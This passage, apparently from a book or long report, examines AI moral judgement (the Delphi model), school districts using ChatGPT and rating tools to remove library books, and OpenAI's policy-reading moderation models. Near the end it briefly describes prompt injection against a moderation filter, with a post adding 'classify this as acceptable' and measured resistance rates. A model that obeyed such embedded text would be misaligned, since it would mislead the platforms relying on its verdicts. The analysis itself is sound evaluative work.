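About two-thirds of Delphi's errors with three labels confused "good" with "discretionary", so its score rises a lot when those two count as one. The researchers' best-known comparison, 92.8% for Delphi against 60.2% for GPT-3, uses a different measure for each model. Delphi's figure is the share of its phrases judged plausible, while GPT-3's is the average of its two label scores when given no examples, 52.3% and 68.1%. Delphi's average on the same label measures would be 95.8%, so the comparison understates its lead. But plausibility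 is a lenient test, because someone who would have called an act "okay" might still accept "rude".

The 2025 paper also tested newer models. Without examples, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%, both still below Delphi. Jiang and colleagues concluded that general training on human values had not made these models fully able to predict human moral judgements. The test favoured Delphi, however, because it had learned how answers were labelled in the collections that supplied the questions. Thirty examples can hardly have taught GPT-3 much about morality, but they raised its score on statements from 68.1% to 82.2%, probably by showing it what kind of answer was expected.

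All these scores are out of date, since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and developers have replaced it several times. Later models have come fairly close to human preferences on dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Such results, like Delphi's, measure how well a model's answers match those of a group of people.

### What happened when people changed the wording

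Delphi could respond sensibly to small changes in a situation. It judged "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations of this kind, adding or changing details step by step. Delphi got 88.7% of them right, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 at its best.

Other changes flipped the answer for no good reason. Delphi judged practising drums okay at noon and at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It judged torturing a cat "in secret" cruel, but torturing one "if others don't see it" okay. It also approved of genocide "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues suggest that harmless phrases which usually accompany good acts can lead Delphi to approve of a terrible one. The magazine Nautilus found that Delphi judged "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. In an example from a Carnegie Council article,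 Delphi accepted spending $15 million on a family's Christmas presents but called $15 billion wasteful.

A person who applied a principle about noise or cruelty would not make the mistakes about drums and cats. Those mistakes suggest that Delphi had learned which words tend to go with which verdicts, and that this often, but not always, gives the same result as applying a principle. Some cases are hard for people too. Being in a hurry doesn't excuse running a red light, but an emergency might, and Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* raises the question of how a moral machine should correctly respond in such cases.

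You can learn little about the worst mistakes from an average score. If the public's questions had resembled the researchers' test, an error rate of 7.2% would have meant about 290,000 bad answers in four million. But many visitors set out to provoke Delphi. The Carnegie Council reports that these visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and that the institute added a disclaimer within days. Soon afterwards, visitors had to tick three boxes before they could ask anything.

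### Tests for social bias

To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 descriptions of people. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and they counted any disagreement from Delphi as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. It made no errors about gender or sexual orientation, but its error rate was 6.1% for descriptions of social and economic status, such as "homeless people".

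When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may have come from the original wording, which could also be read as a claim about how the world treats poor people. Even with "should", Delphi denied some rights to homeless people and to people from North Korea. The test used only plain, well-formed sentences, so Delphi could have a low error rate on it and still give the ugly answers that visitors got.

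To improve the model, the researchers then selected 78,131 of the public's queries, many about gender, race or other identities, and asked at least three crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answer to each. The retrained model's answers disagreed with 0.7% of the original statements, and the model, called Delphi+, did about as well as before on the Norm Bank. Crowdworkers still supplied the verdicts, but the researchers decided which subjects needed more verdicts.

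### From moral verdicts to filtering

If Delphi had learned something general about right and wrong, it should have needed few examples to learn to recognise hate speech. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training Delphi on 100 labelled posts from DynaHate, a collection that people built over four rounds, partly by writing posts to fool a classifier. For comparison, they trained two other models on the same posts: plain T5 and the common-sense version of T5 from which they had built Delphi.

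All three models scored between 86 and 87 out of 100 on new posts from the first round, which supplied the training examples. The measure gives hateful and acceptable posts equal weight. On the later, harder rounds, Delphi scored 67.6, the common-sense model 62.3 and plain T5 56.1. Delphi's advantage therefore appeared on unfamiliar posts, where a moderator most needs help because people keep inventing new forms of abuse.

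But the Norm Bank included 28,000 social media posts that people had judged for offensiveness, and the other two models had not trained on it. Delphi's advantage may have come from those posts rather than from the moral judgements of everyday situations. Testing a version of Delphi trained without the posts would help to show which. On Latent Hatred, a collection of tweets from hate groups and their followers that includes much indirect abuse, Delphi's accuracy after 100 examples was 71.0%, about four points higher than that of the other models. It still misjudged nearly three tweets in ten, far too many for it to remove posts unaided.

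The researchers also used Delphi to filter stories written by another program. At each step, the program proposed five next sentences, Delphi scored the story with each one, and the program normally kept the sentence that gave the best moral score. Human raters then scored the finished stories for qualities such as care and fairness, and these stories did 12% to 31% better than those from the strongest alternative method. One passage the researchers counted as inferior describes a boy who is happy to have made other children jealous. Many characters in fiction behave worse than that, so a filter that prefers virtuous characters would be a poor way to judge a novel's serious value.

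### Averages, prescriptions and debate

Delphi's scores are good evidence that it could predict which verdicts American crowdworkers would accept on everyday matters. They are evidence that the verdicts were right only to the extent that the crowd was right. Talat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. That guess could be checked by weighing the ox, but there is no comparable way to check a moral judgement. They also mention that most people in some parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma people. A model trained on those people's judgements could reproduce the prejudice and score well for doing so.

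In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that averaging might still help. If there are objective moral truths, the average of many people's judgements may approach them, as the average of many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. If there aren't, the judgements are at least the material from which people construct a morality. They take no side on which view is correct. But asking more people doesn't remove a prejudice they share, just as it doesn't remove the annotators' shared ignorance of a dialect.

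Talat and colleagues also object that Delphi produces judgements about what people ought to do, such as "It's wrong", whereas a social scientist who reports that most people disapprove of an act is describing opinion. They argue that a system which produces such judgements creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend. Delphi's makers call it descriptive and say that nobody should use it for advice. They compare it with the World Values Survey, which has published people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them.

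The comparison would be stronger if Delphi's answers looked like survey results, which give a percentage, a population and a date. Delphi returned two or three words with none of these. It could have answered "most American crowdworkers would call this rude", which a reader could accept as a fact and still reject as advice. But better wording would not help someone whose post a filter removed because of the prediction.

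Talat and colleagues also argue that ethics depends on debate. Slavery once had wide support in the United States, and people changed that by disagreeing with the majority. A model that turns existing judgements into verdicts appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to argue back, which they call "populism without democracy". The peer-reviewed version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), goes further and concludes that automating ethical decisions is incompatible with ethics as a social project.

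That conclusion seems too strong for a website that only displays verdicts. Delphi's answers spread on social media because people disagreed with them, so if anything they started arguments. The conclusion is more plausible for a system that acts on its verdicts without showing them. Talat and colleagues imagine a moral model inside an autonomous machine, whose users could not see the judgement they needed to challenge.

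Talat and colleagues add that taking part in a debate requires agency, which language models lack because they imitate text without understanding it or meaning to communicate anything. No one can hold Delphi to account, either. A crowdworker could defend a judgement about a quarrel between flatmates, but Delphi combined thousands of such judgements into new verdicts that no crowdworker had seen or agreed to. Talat and colleagues would rather treat models as we treat seat belts, which make people safer without any grasp of ethics. Today's language models can give reasons and answer objections, which Delphi couldn't, so this argument now depends more on whether an agent must also understand and intend what it says.

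### Adding rules to learned judgements

Talat and colleagues had also argued that a model built from conflicting judgements would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting judgements. In 1951 the American philosopher John Rawls proposed that philosophers look for patterns in people's verdicts on particular cases. By 1971 he thought ethics had to "work from both ends", so that principles of justice could overturn a common verdict and a firm verdict could show that a principle needed changing. Delphi only looked for patterns in verdicts, as its makers accept. Talat and colleagues had complained that the original work represented almost exclusively the views of computer scientists. By the time of the reply, Jiang's team included a philosopher, Regina Rini.

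The 2025 paper tries to supply some of the missing half with a system called Delphi-Hybrid. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it splits the description into "shooting a bear" and "save your child" and generates paraphrases of the whole. Delphi labels each of these. Another program infers likely consequences and motives, and rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten principles of common morality, such as not killing and not causing pain, add labels of their own. The system then looks for contradictions and chooses which labels to keep by maximising

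Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + Σ *xᵢⱼ*

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if the system keeps label *i* and 0 if it drops it, and *wᵢ* is the label's weight. The second sum covers pairs of labels that contradict each other, and *xᵢⱼ* is 1 unless the system keeps both. Jiang and colleagues gave a weight of 3 to Delphi's labels for the original description and its paraphrases, and a weight of 1 to its labels for the parts and to the rules. The final verdict is a majority vote among the kept labels.

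Suppose Delphi labels a description of a killing "okay" but labels two paraphrases "wrong", and one part of the description and one rule also come out as "wrong". The first three labels are worth 3 points each and the last two are worth 1 each, so keeping all five scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11. Dropping the "okay" loses 3 points but gains 4, one for each "wrong" label it contradicted. The total is then 12, so the system drops the "okay" and gives the verdict "wrong".

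Now suppose Delphi makes the same mistake on the description and its only paraphrase, and two rules against killing both give "wrong". There are again four contradictions. Keeping everything scores 8, dropping Delphi's two labels scores 6, and dropping the two rules scores 10, so the system discards the rules and answers "okay". With these weights, Delphi's labels can outweigh the rules, which work more like extra votes than the constraints the paper describes.

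The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on provocative queries from the public website, but 2.0% lower on ordinary Norm Bank examples. Its verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was negative. A developer can trace which labels the system kept or dropped and where they came from, then change a rule or a weight. This makes mistakes easier to correct than in Delphi, where the learned judgements are spread across billions of numbers. But the developer has to decide how many learned verdicts it should take to override a rule against killing.

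## School libraries that asked AI which books to remove

Delphi's makers said nobody should act on its moral verdicts. In 2023, school administrators in Mason City, Iowa, asked ChatGPT whether particular library books described a sex act. This sounded like a question of fact, and the administrators acted on the answers.

Senate File 496, a state law that had taken effect on 1 July, required school libraries to hold only "age-appropriate" books and excluded any with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reports that from January 2024 an employee who knowingly broke the law could face a disciplinary hearing. According to Iowa Starting Line, a teacher could lose their licence as a result of the hearing. The state gave districts no guidance on how to comply. Mason City had nine school libraries and hundreds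 of classroom collections, and nobody had formally challenged a library book there in more than twenty years.

Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent for curriculum and a former English teacher, later described the process in a *New York Times* essay. According to Exman, the district combined several lists of commonly challenged books. It then deleted from the combined list the books challenged for reasons other than sex and the books it didn't own, which left about 50 titles. The administrators asked ChatGPT whether each book contained a description of a sex act, and it answered yes for 19, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*. The district took those 19 books off the shelves and put them in storage.

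The administrators also looked the 19 titles up on two book-review websites, and read or reread several of the books. ChatGPT had been wrong about three of the 19 (about 16%): Sherman Alexie's *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian*, Lois Duncan's *Killing Mr. Griffin* and *Friday Night Lights*, which is about a high-school football team. The district put those three back and removed the other 16. The district's teacher librarian had earlier looked at the list and found nothing surprising, but that quick look was a poor substitute for reading the books.

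Exman doesn't describe any similar check on the 30 or so books that ChatGPT cleared. A wrongly cleared book would stay in the classroom and could get a teacher into trouble.

### A "more objective" question

In Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books*, Exman explained that she chose her question because she thought age-appropriateness was "pretty subjective", whereas the rule about sex acts was "more objective". In Moor's terms, she replaced a fuzzy standard with a fairly clear one.

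The swap had the advantage of letting her find ChatGPT's mistakes, since anyone who reads *Friday Night Lights* can check whether it has a sex scene. If the question had been whether the book suits a 14-year-old, she could have disagreed with ChatGPT's answer but could hardly have shown it was false.

But checking whether a book describes a sex act doesn't settle whether it is age-appropriate. Under the statute, such a description is enough to make a book unsuitable, but a book without one can be unsuitable too. A novel full of torture, for example, might be wrong for ten-year-olds. The district left such books alone when it dropped from consideration any titles challenged for reasons other than sex. That was probably wise, since no local parent had complained about any of them, but it was the district's own decision about what "age-appropriate" should mean in practice.

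State legislators had made the more important judgement, that one sex scene disqualifies a book for every pupil up to the age of 18, whatever the scene's purpose. The law did not let Iowa librarians consider a work's serious value, as a court applying the obscenity test must. KIOW, an Iowa radio station, reported that the legislators exempted religious texts, so they evidently thought that some books were worth keeping despite the sex in them. Pat Hamilton, Mason City's superintendent, told Pendharkar that even if a review committee had voted to keep the 19 books, the district would have risked breaking the law.

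This left ChatGPT only to recognise descriptions of sex acts. But Exman recalls that whenever it answered yes, it said "Yes, but" and then commented on the scene's literary value or its place in the story. She had to ignore these comments because the legislators had already ruled out such considerations.

Even the narrow question leaves some room for interpretation. Raw Story's *Iowa GOP using 'fear' to 'unleash a frenzy of book-banning'*, summarising a *Washington Post* column, says that "sex act" is a vague term and that the vagueness pushes schools to remove too much. The Iowa Code does define a sex act, so "description" may be harder to interpret. If a narrator says in half a sentence that she was raped, it isn't obvious whether she has described a sex act or only mentioned one.

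### Titles without texts

The administrators gave ChatGPT only the books' titles. It may have had the full text of some of them in its training data, but it may have known others only from reviews, summaries and arguments about whether schools should stock them. The administrators couldn't tell which. Every book was on the list because it had a reputation for sexual content, so a model that relied on reputation would have tended to answer yes. ChatGPT answered no for more than 30 of them, so it wasn't simply repeating the complaints.

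Popular Science asked ChatGPT a different question about the 19 titles, whether any of them contained "explicit or sexual scenes". ChatGPT put only four in the explicit category. It classified six as having mature themes but not necessarily explicit content, and nine as having little or no explicit sexual content. When the magazine asked again about one of the nine, Khaled Hosseini's *The Kite Runner*, its answer confirmed that the novel describes a sexual assault.

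The magazine took this as evidence that ChatGPT was inconsistent. It may have been, but a novel can describe an assault without being explicit, so both answers about *The Kite Runner* could be true. But one answer would have kept the book on the shelf and the other would have removed it, so small differences in wording mattered a great deal. The administrators had taken their wording from the statute without knowing how ChatGPT would interpret it.

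### Exman's defence and her critics

Exman argues that the district used AI to keep books. The method let it remove only what the law strictly required, and more than 30 doubtful titles stayed. Other Iowa districts told teachers to take out every book they hadn't read or couldn't fully remember. As a result, a former student of hers who teaches elsewhere in the state was left with three of her five classroom bookshelves empty. The district's 16 removals are few compared with the statewide count in *Nearly 3,400 Books Were Banned in Iowa*, by PEN America, a free-expression organisation that counts school book removals.

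The district's restraint is a good defence against the charge that Mason City was unusually eager to ban books. It is a weaker defence of ChatGPT, because most of the restraint came from the earlier steps, which narrowed thousands of books to about 50. Exman told the Cedar Rapids *Gazette* that it was "simply not feasible to read every book". That was true of the whole collection but not of the shortlist, since ten teachers could have read five books each before the penalties began in January. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* (2023) quotes her as saying that the aim was to protect teachers from personal liability, and reading the shortlist would have protected them better.

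PEN America called the use of ChatGPT "deeply misguided" and warned that generative AI can miss context and intent. Schroeder and Winters, in *AI Harm Report*, a commentary for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, likewise object that the program can't read context accurately. This was a fair criticism of the technology in 2023, but it doesn't quite apply here, because Iowa's rule made context irrelevant and even a sensitive human reader who applied it honestly would have had to remove *Beloved*.

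Deborah Caldwell-Stone of the American Library Association told Pendharkar that the district should have followed its existing policy and relied on trained librarians and teachers. The librarians and teachers would probably have caught the three mistakes sooner, but if Hamilton was right about the law, they could not have kept the other 16 books in the libraries.

Another complaint was that software made a political decision look neutral. "AI is not banning books. Republicans are," wrote The Intercept (2023). Exman had said she wanted "a defensible process", and a yes from a computer is easier to defend to an angry official than a teacher's opinion. But her essay is open about the politics. It names the law, blames the legislators behind it, and calls the public outrage "righteous and necessary". The headlines were more likely to obscure the politics, because they treated ChatGPT as the one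 banning books.

### Rating tools and Utah's statewide rule

In Mason City, reluctant officials used a chatbot to comply with a law. By 2026, campaigners who wanted books removed were building their own tools. 404 Media's *‘BLOCKADE’* describes several of them, including the tool BLOCKADE, which sends a book's file to a model from OpenAI or xAI. The tool's script lists roughly 300 words with severity scores that contribute to the book's overall score. The user can export the result as a "risk profile" that looks much like the book reports campaigners used to write by hand.

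BLOCKADE has the book's text, which ChatGPT may not have had in Mason City, but its word list has a problem that the library filters of 2000 also had. In Laurie Halse Anderson's *Speak*, a teenager stops talking after she is raped. If "rape" has a high severity score, the novel's score could rise each time she uses the word to say what happened to her.

The script also defines educational inappropriateness as "content offensive to conservative values", and tells the model to leave out any explanation. Exman replaced a vague standard with a narrow question whose answer she could check, whereas BLOCKADE bases its score on a standard at least as vague as "age-appropriate". Jeremy Blackburn, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, told 404 Media that asking for an explanation would be very useful with this kind of content. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a score reflects a sex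 scene, a swear word or the model's prediction of what conservatives dislike.

People are more involved at Rated Books, a site run by the Utah campaigner Brooke Stephens. Its reviewers pick out passages and ask Gemini and ChatGPT whether the passages violate state law. A screenshot of the ratings had columns headed "Gemini AI Rater 2" and "ChatGPT Rater 3", but Stephens said three humans were involved in each review. Stephens had also noticed that AI tends to find violations where a person would not. An affiliated project sells scans by NarraTrue, a program that returns page numbers and word-for-word excerpts for $5. Readers can at least check these against the book, but the excerpts are listed without their surrounding text.

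Campaigners attach such reviews to formal challenges, and a committee in each school district decides. Under Utah's "bright-line" rule, certain depictions of sexual conduct automatically count as having no serious value for minors. Planned Parenthood's *H.B. 29 Sensitive Material Review Amendments*, an opponent's guide to the 2024 law, explains that the law calls books that cross this line "objective sensitive material". For other indecent books, called "subjective sensitive material", a committee must still consider literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Once three districts, or two districts and five charter schools, have found a book to be objective sensitive material, every public school in the state must remove it. More than two dozen titles had been removed this way by the time of 404 Media's report. Price (2025) notes in *New Policy Brief From PEN America* that Judy Blume's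 *Forever...* is among the books barred statewide.

The law's sponsor, Ken Ivory, defended uniformity in the Daily Herald by comparing indecent books to cocaine, which isn't legal in one county and illegal in the next. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can identify cocaine but can't determine whether a novel is indecent. Another legislator, Moss, said of the two categories, "They're both subjective", according to News From The States' *Utah Legislature OKs bill making it easier to ban ‘indecent’ books*. That goes a little too far, since a rule about specified acts is easier to apply consistently than one about literary value. But "objective" describes how the rule is applied, not whether the legislature drew the line in the right place.

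Requiring three districts to agree would protect against mistakes if the committees judged independently. Suppose campaigners challenge an acceptable book in three districts, and each committee has a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly removing it. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three wrongly remove it is 1 in 1,000. If all three rely on the same misleading review, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance could be close to 1 in 10.

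Jessica Horton, who runs a group that monitors book challenges in Davis School District, told 404 Media that she had won appeals where committees had relied on Rated Books reviews that took a book out of context. Her success shows that people can correct a bad rating, provided that somebody appeals and those hearing the appeal look at the book.

### Texas and the copying of lists

Texas had the most cases. Its Senate Bill 13, in force since September 2025, forbids "indecent" and "profane" material in school libraries and requires school boards to approve purchases. beSpacific's *Texas schools are using AI to screen library books*, quoting the *Austin American-Statesman*, reports that ChatGPT flagged 57 books for the Pearland district, including a graphic adaptation of *Lord of the Flies* and several books with "queer" in the title. The board approved some of them because its libraries already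 had copies. In Leander, administrators used AI for the first stage of a review and then checked the results by hand. The Forward found that they still "paused" about 40 books, including *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *Les Misérables*. PEN America says the software assessed books for "DEI content" (diversity, equity and inclusion) under a separate state law, so it was apparently not screening for sexual content.

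Bookmarked, a Dallas company, had at least 150 Texas districts as customers when K-12 Dive interviewed its chief executive, Steve Wandler. He said the software compared titles with online publicity, with lists of books that other districts had banned, and with lists published by groups such as Moms for Liberty and PEN America. It did not examine the contents of the books. PEN America compiles its lists to protest against bans, so its protest against one removal could help cause another. Wandler conceded that the data was partly "hearsay", and said a version able to analyse the books themselves would follow in August. Yet Bookmarked's emails to the New Braunfels district, which 404 Media obtained, had already offered AI content analysis and promised a "truly defensible process".

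New Braunfels temporarily closed its secondary school libraries in October 2025 while it reviewed a collection of more than 195,000 items. By K-12 Dive's count, it then removed, restricted or moved to older age groups about 1,500 books, including memoirs by Barack Obama and Bill Clinton and three titles by Jane Austen. Staff made the final decisions and had doubts about the flags. One librarian wrote that Bookmarked seemed to flag more books each time they ran it. The district had decided that problem content should be pervasive in the book as a whole, but she suspected that the software flagged books with any such content.

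PEN America counted 11,982 school book bans in 2025–26, the most it has recorded, according to an Associated Press report (Italie, 2026, in *PEN America*). The count includes temporary removals. Alaska Native News' *Led by Florida and Texas, US Book Bans Surge to Record 12,000* (2026) puts more than 8,100 of the bans in Texas and quotes PEN's finding that AI sometimes recommended removing books because other places had banned them, "creating a snowball effect". The most frequently banned title, with 25 removals, was Patricia McCormick's *Sold*, a novel about a girl sold into sexual slavery. It was also one of Mason City's 16. The total doesn't show whether 25 groups of people read *Sold* and objected to it, or a few did and the rest copied them.

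In *H.B. No. 4448*, a bill introduced in 2025, the Texas legislator Hickland proposed requiring an approved company to scan every book with AI before a school bought it, and a person to verify the result. For each flagged book, the company would have to report the passage, its context and the reasons for the rating, which is far more than BLOCKADE provides. The bill also set a minimum accuracy of 95%, but didn't specify whether this applied to wrongly flagged books, missed books or both.

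### Asking the opposite question

A similar dispute arose at the Lowry Academy in Salford, England, in March 2026. Index on Censorship's *Greater Manchester school library censorship* (2026) reports that nearly 200 books were removed from the school library and that the librarian lost her career after a safeguarding complaint. According to LBC, senior staff had used AI to pick out the books, and the AI-generated summary included a warning that George Orwell's *1984* had "themes of torture, violence, sexual coercion". The school disputes the librarian's account. In a statement carried by Vibe 107.6, it said that it had sorted the books into age categories and returned all but a very small number to the shelves.

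The summary of *1984* is accurate. Orwell's novel does contain torture, and a better model's summary would include it too. But a list of themes can't settle whether teenagers should read about torture.

In *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, a post for the American Library Association, Stroshane (2026) instead asked ChatGPT to summarise the educational merits of books from a mostly AI-generated list of 2,266 titles. The lieutenant governor of Texas had used the list when he threatened to cut school funding. ChatGPT found merits even in the books he disliked most, including Ellen Hopkins's *Crank*, which had also been on Mason City's list.

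Stroshane concludes that the "mechanical objectivity" people see in AI is an illusion, because the prompt shapes the answer. The experiment supports that conclusion, but not the further claim that the answers rebut the case against the books, because asking for a book's merits is as leading as asking for its dangers. Stroshane also recommends, more soundly, that trained educators and librarians decide doubtful cases with the full text in front of them.

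Stroshane also argues that a school district discriminates by viewpoint if it builds a political or religious group's rating scale into its prompts, contrary to the Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Island Trees v. Pico*. *Pico* had no majority opinion, so it is a weaker precedent than the post implies. No court appears to have ruled on AI screening itself by early December 2026. Judges lifted an injunction that had blocked Iowa's law, according to The Gazette, but that dispute was about what the law prohibits, not how districts search for prohibited material.

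If such a case comes, the prompt may be useful evidence. *Pico* depended largely on why officials had removed the books, and motives are hard to prove when a committee has only talked. A prompt for content "offensive to conservative values" puts the motive in writing. Mason City's prompt would be much less useful to a judge, because it only repeated the statute's wording.

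## Language models that apply a written policy and give reasons

Mason City's administrators gave ChatGPT a phrase from a statute and the titles of some books. In October 2025 OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, that it had trained to make the same kind of judgment with more information. The operator supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Anyone can download the models, so a forum or a school could run one on its own computers.

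### What changes when the filter reads the policy

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a conventional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and learns only from labelled examples. If a company changes its mind about topless photographs, it has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the company edits the written policy, and the model applies the new version to the next post. The policy can be about anything. OpenAI's examples include a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating.

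Training still uses labelled examples, though. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding a model when its verdicts under a policy matched those of human experts. The model learned how to get from a policy to a verdict, but it may also have learned the experts' habits of interpretation. Even if an operator writes the whole policy, the model may therefore apply the experts' sense of a word like "explicit" instead of the operator's.

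OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria and a few examples from near the boundary. The policy should also specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually" because they confuse the model. This advice favours what Weinberg called rules over standards. But people often write "usually" because they know there will be exceptions they haven't thought of, and deleting the word leaves the model without instructions for them.

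Policies can also be too long for the model. According to the guide, early testing suggests that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the model can handle about 10,000. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted the words in four platforms' policies and found 3,014 for the social network Bluesky and 26,298 for Meta. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, Meta's policy would be about 34,000 tokens. A large platform would have to shorten its policy or divide it, and whoever shortened it would decide which exceptions to give the filter.

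### One post under two versions of a rule

Suppose a forum has these rules about nudity:

- N1: A photograph that shows an uncovered female nipple violates the policy.
- N2: N1 does not apply if the purpose of the post is to inform people about a medical condition or its treatment.
- N3: N2 does not apply if the post advertises sexual services or paid sexual pictures.

A woman posts a photograph of her bare chest six weeks after breast cancer surgery. One breast is scarred, and the nipple of the other is visible. Her caption reads "Six weeks on and feeling gorgeous. Check yours, ladies. More on my page." Because gpt-oss-safeguard accepts only text, another program would first have to describe the photograph. Many other models can process the image directly.

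*LPG* (2026) presents a design for this type of filter in which the model reasons in a fixed order. It first analyses the intent behind the content, then picks out the relevant rules and assesses each one, and finally gives a verdict with the numbers of any rules violated. For this post, the reasoning might go as follows.

1. Intent: the caption encourages other women to examine their breasts, and the scar fits that purpose. The woman is also showing off her recovery, and "More on my page" could be an advertisement.
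2. Rules: N1 covers the photograph because a nipple is visible. N2 exempts it if showing the result of surgery and urging a check counts as informing people. N3 would cancel the exemption if she were selling sexual pictures, but nothing in the post establishes that she is.
3. Verdict: no violation, because of N2.

N2 is the weak point because it refers to "the purpose" of a post, and this post has at least two. The model has to decide whether one medical purpose is enough, and another model could reasonably decide that it isn't.

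Now suppose the forum changes N2 to exempt only posts published by hospitals, health charities and public health bodies. The intent behind the post is the same, but it no longer matters. The model checks who published the photograph, finds a private individual, and returns a violation of N1. The edit took a minute and required no retraining. The new rule is much easier to apply consistently, but it would have removed the Brazilian breast cancer post.

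The forum could instead keep the old N2 and add a rule that sends posts with mixed purposes to a reviewer. The model would then only have to detect mixed purposes.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI compared the two models with its general model gpt-5-thinking, Safety Reasoner, and the gpt-oss models it had built them from. In the first test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it classified the text correctly under all of them. The other two tests used public datasets, one that OpenAI had released in 2022 and ToxicChat, which consists of people's messages to a chatbot. For these, OpenAI reported F1, which combines precision (*P*, the share of flags that are right) and recall (*R*, the share of violations caught) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so a model scores well only if both are high.

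| Model | All policies correct | 2022 collection, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% understates how often the model applies a single policy correctly, because it counts only the cases where the model got every policy right. If there were five policies and the model's mistakes on them were independent, being right about 86% of the time on each would give a score of about 47%. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) doesn't give the number of policies, so the score is mainly useful for comparing models. The special training added about 14 percentage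 points for the larger model on this test but only two or three on the public collections.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on everything. In sensitive areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts Safety Reasoner will examine. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of the computing in some of OpenAI's launches. Safety Reasoner also never examines the violations that the classifiers miss. If the classifiers forward 95% of violations and Safety Reasoner recognises 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%.

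The technical report describes a third weakness. Because the model follows written instructions, it may also follow instructions in the text it is classifying, a problem that a list of forbidden words doesn't have. One test put a prohibition in the system message, where an operator's policy goes, and then tried to get the model to break it through the user's message, where the post goes. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both worse than the gpt-oss models they came from. The test involved chat, not moderation, so the rate for real posts could be higher or lower. OpenAI argues that this resistance matters less here because the recommended uses are internal, but a moderation filter reads text from strangers, and some of them would add "classify this as acceptable" to a post.

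The evidence on languages is also indirect. OpenAI gave the models a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that the exam doesn't measure classification under a policy, but a model that understands Yoruba less well than Spanish is probably also worse at spotting a threat or a joke in it.

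### Later models and a trained rival

OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a successor by early December 2026. In March it published *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), a set of policies for the same model that developers can use instead of writing their own. In November, OpenAI (2026) published the details of its next specialised filter, which detects images of child sexual abuse and returns to the older method of training a classifier. That choice makes sense for material whose definition shouldn't vary between websites.

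Other developers have continued with written policies. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a much smaller model that handles pictures and several languages and accepts a policy in ordinary prose. Operators who want to audit its decisions can have it write a short explanation citing the violated categories before it gives a verdict, or they can skip this step for speed.

Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge to this approach in *Iris Content Guard*. Their classifier was trained on one policy with 14 categories of harm and is not given a policy when in use. It outputs 14 scores between 0 and 1, without reasons. They tested it on 3,195 requests to chatbots and 4,338 replies, and gave the written policy to gpt-oss-safeguard and several other models.

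On requests, Iris had an F1 of 88.8%, compared with 74.7% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard and 76.5% for the smaller. On replies it scored 89.0%, compared with 64.7% and 67.9% for the other two. It also used about a third of the computing. The test favoured Iris, because Iris and the questions came from the same company and Iris had trained on the policy, which the others were reading for the first time. A panel of language models supplied the labels for the replies. But the result agrees with OpenAI's own warning about trained classifiers. A general model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, came within 0.3 points of Iris on requests just by reading the policy.

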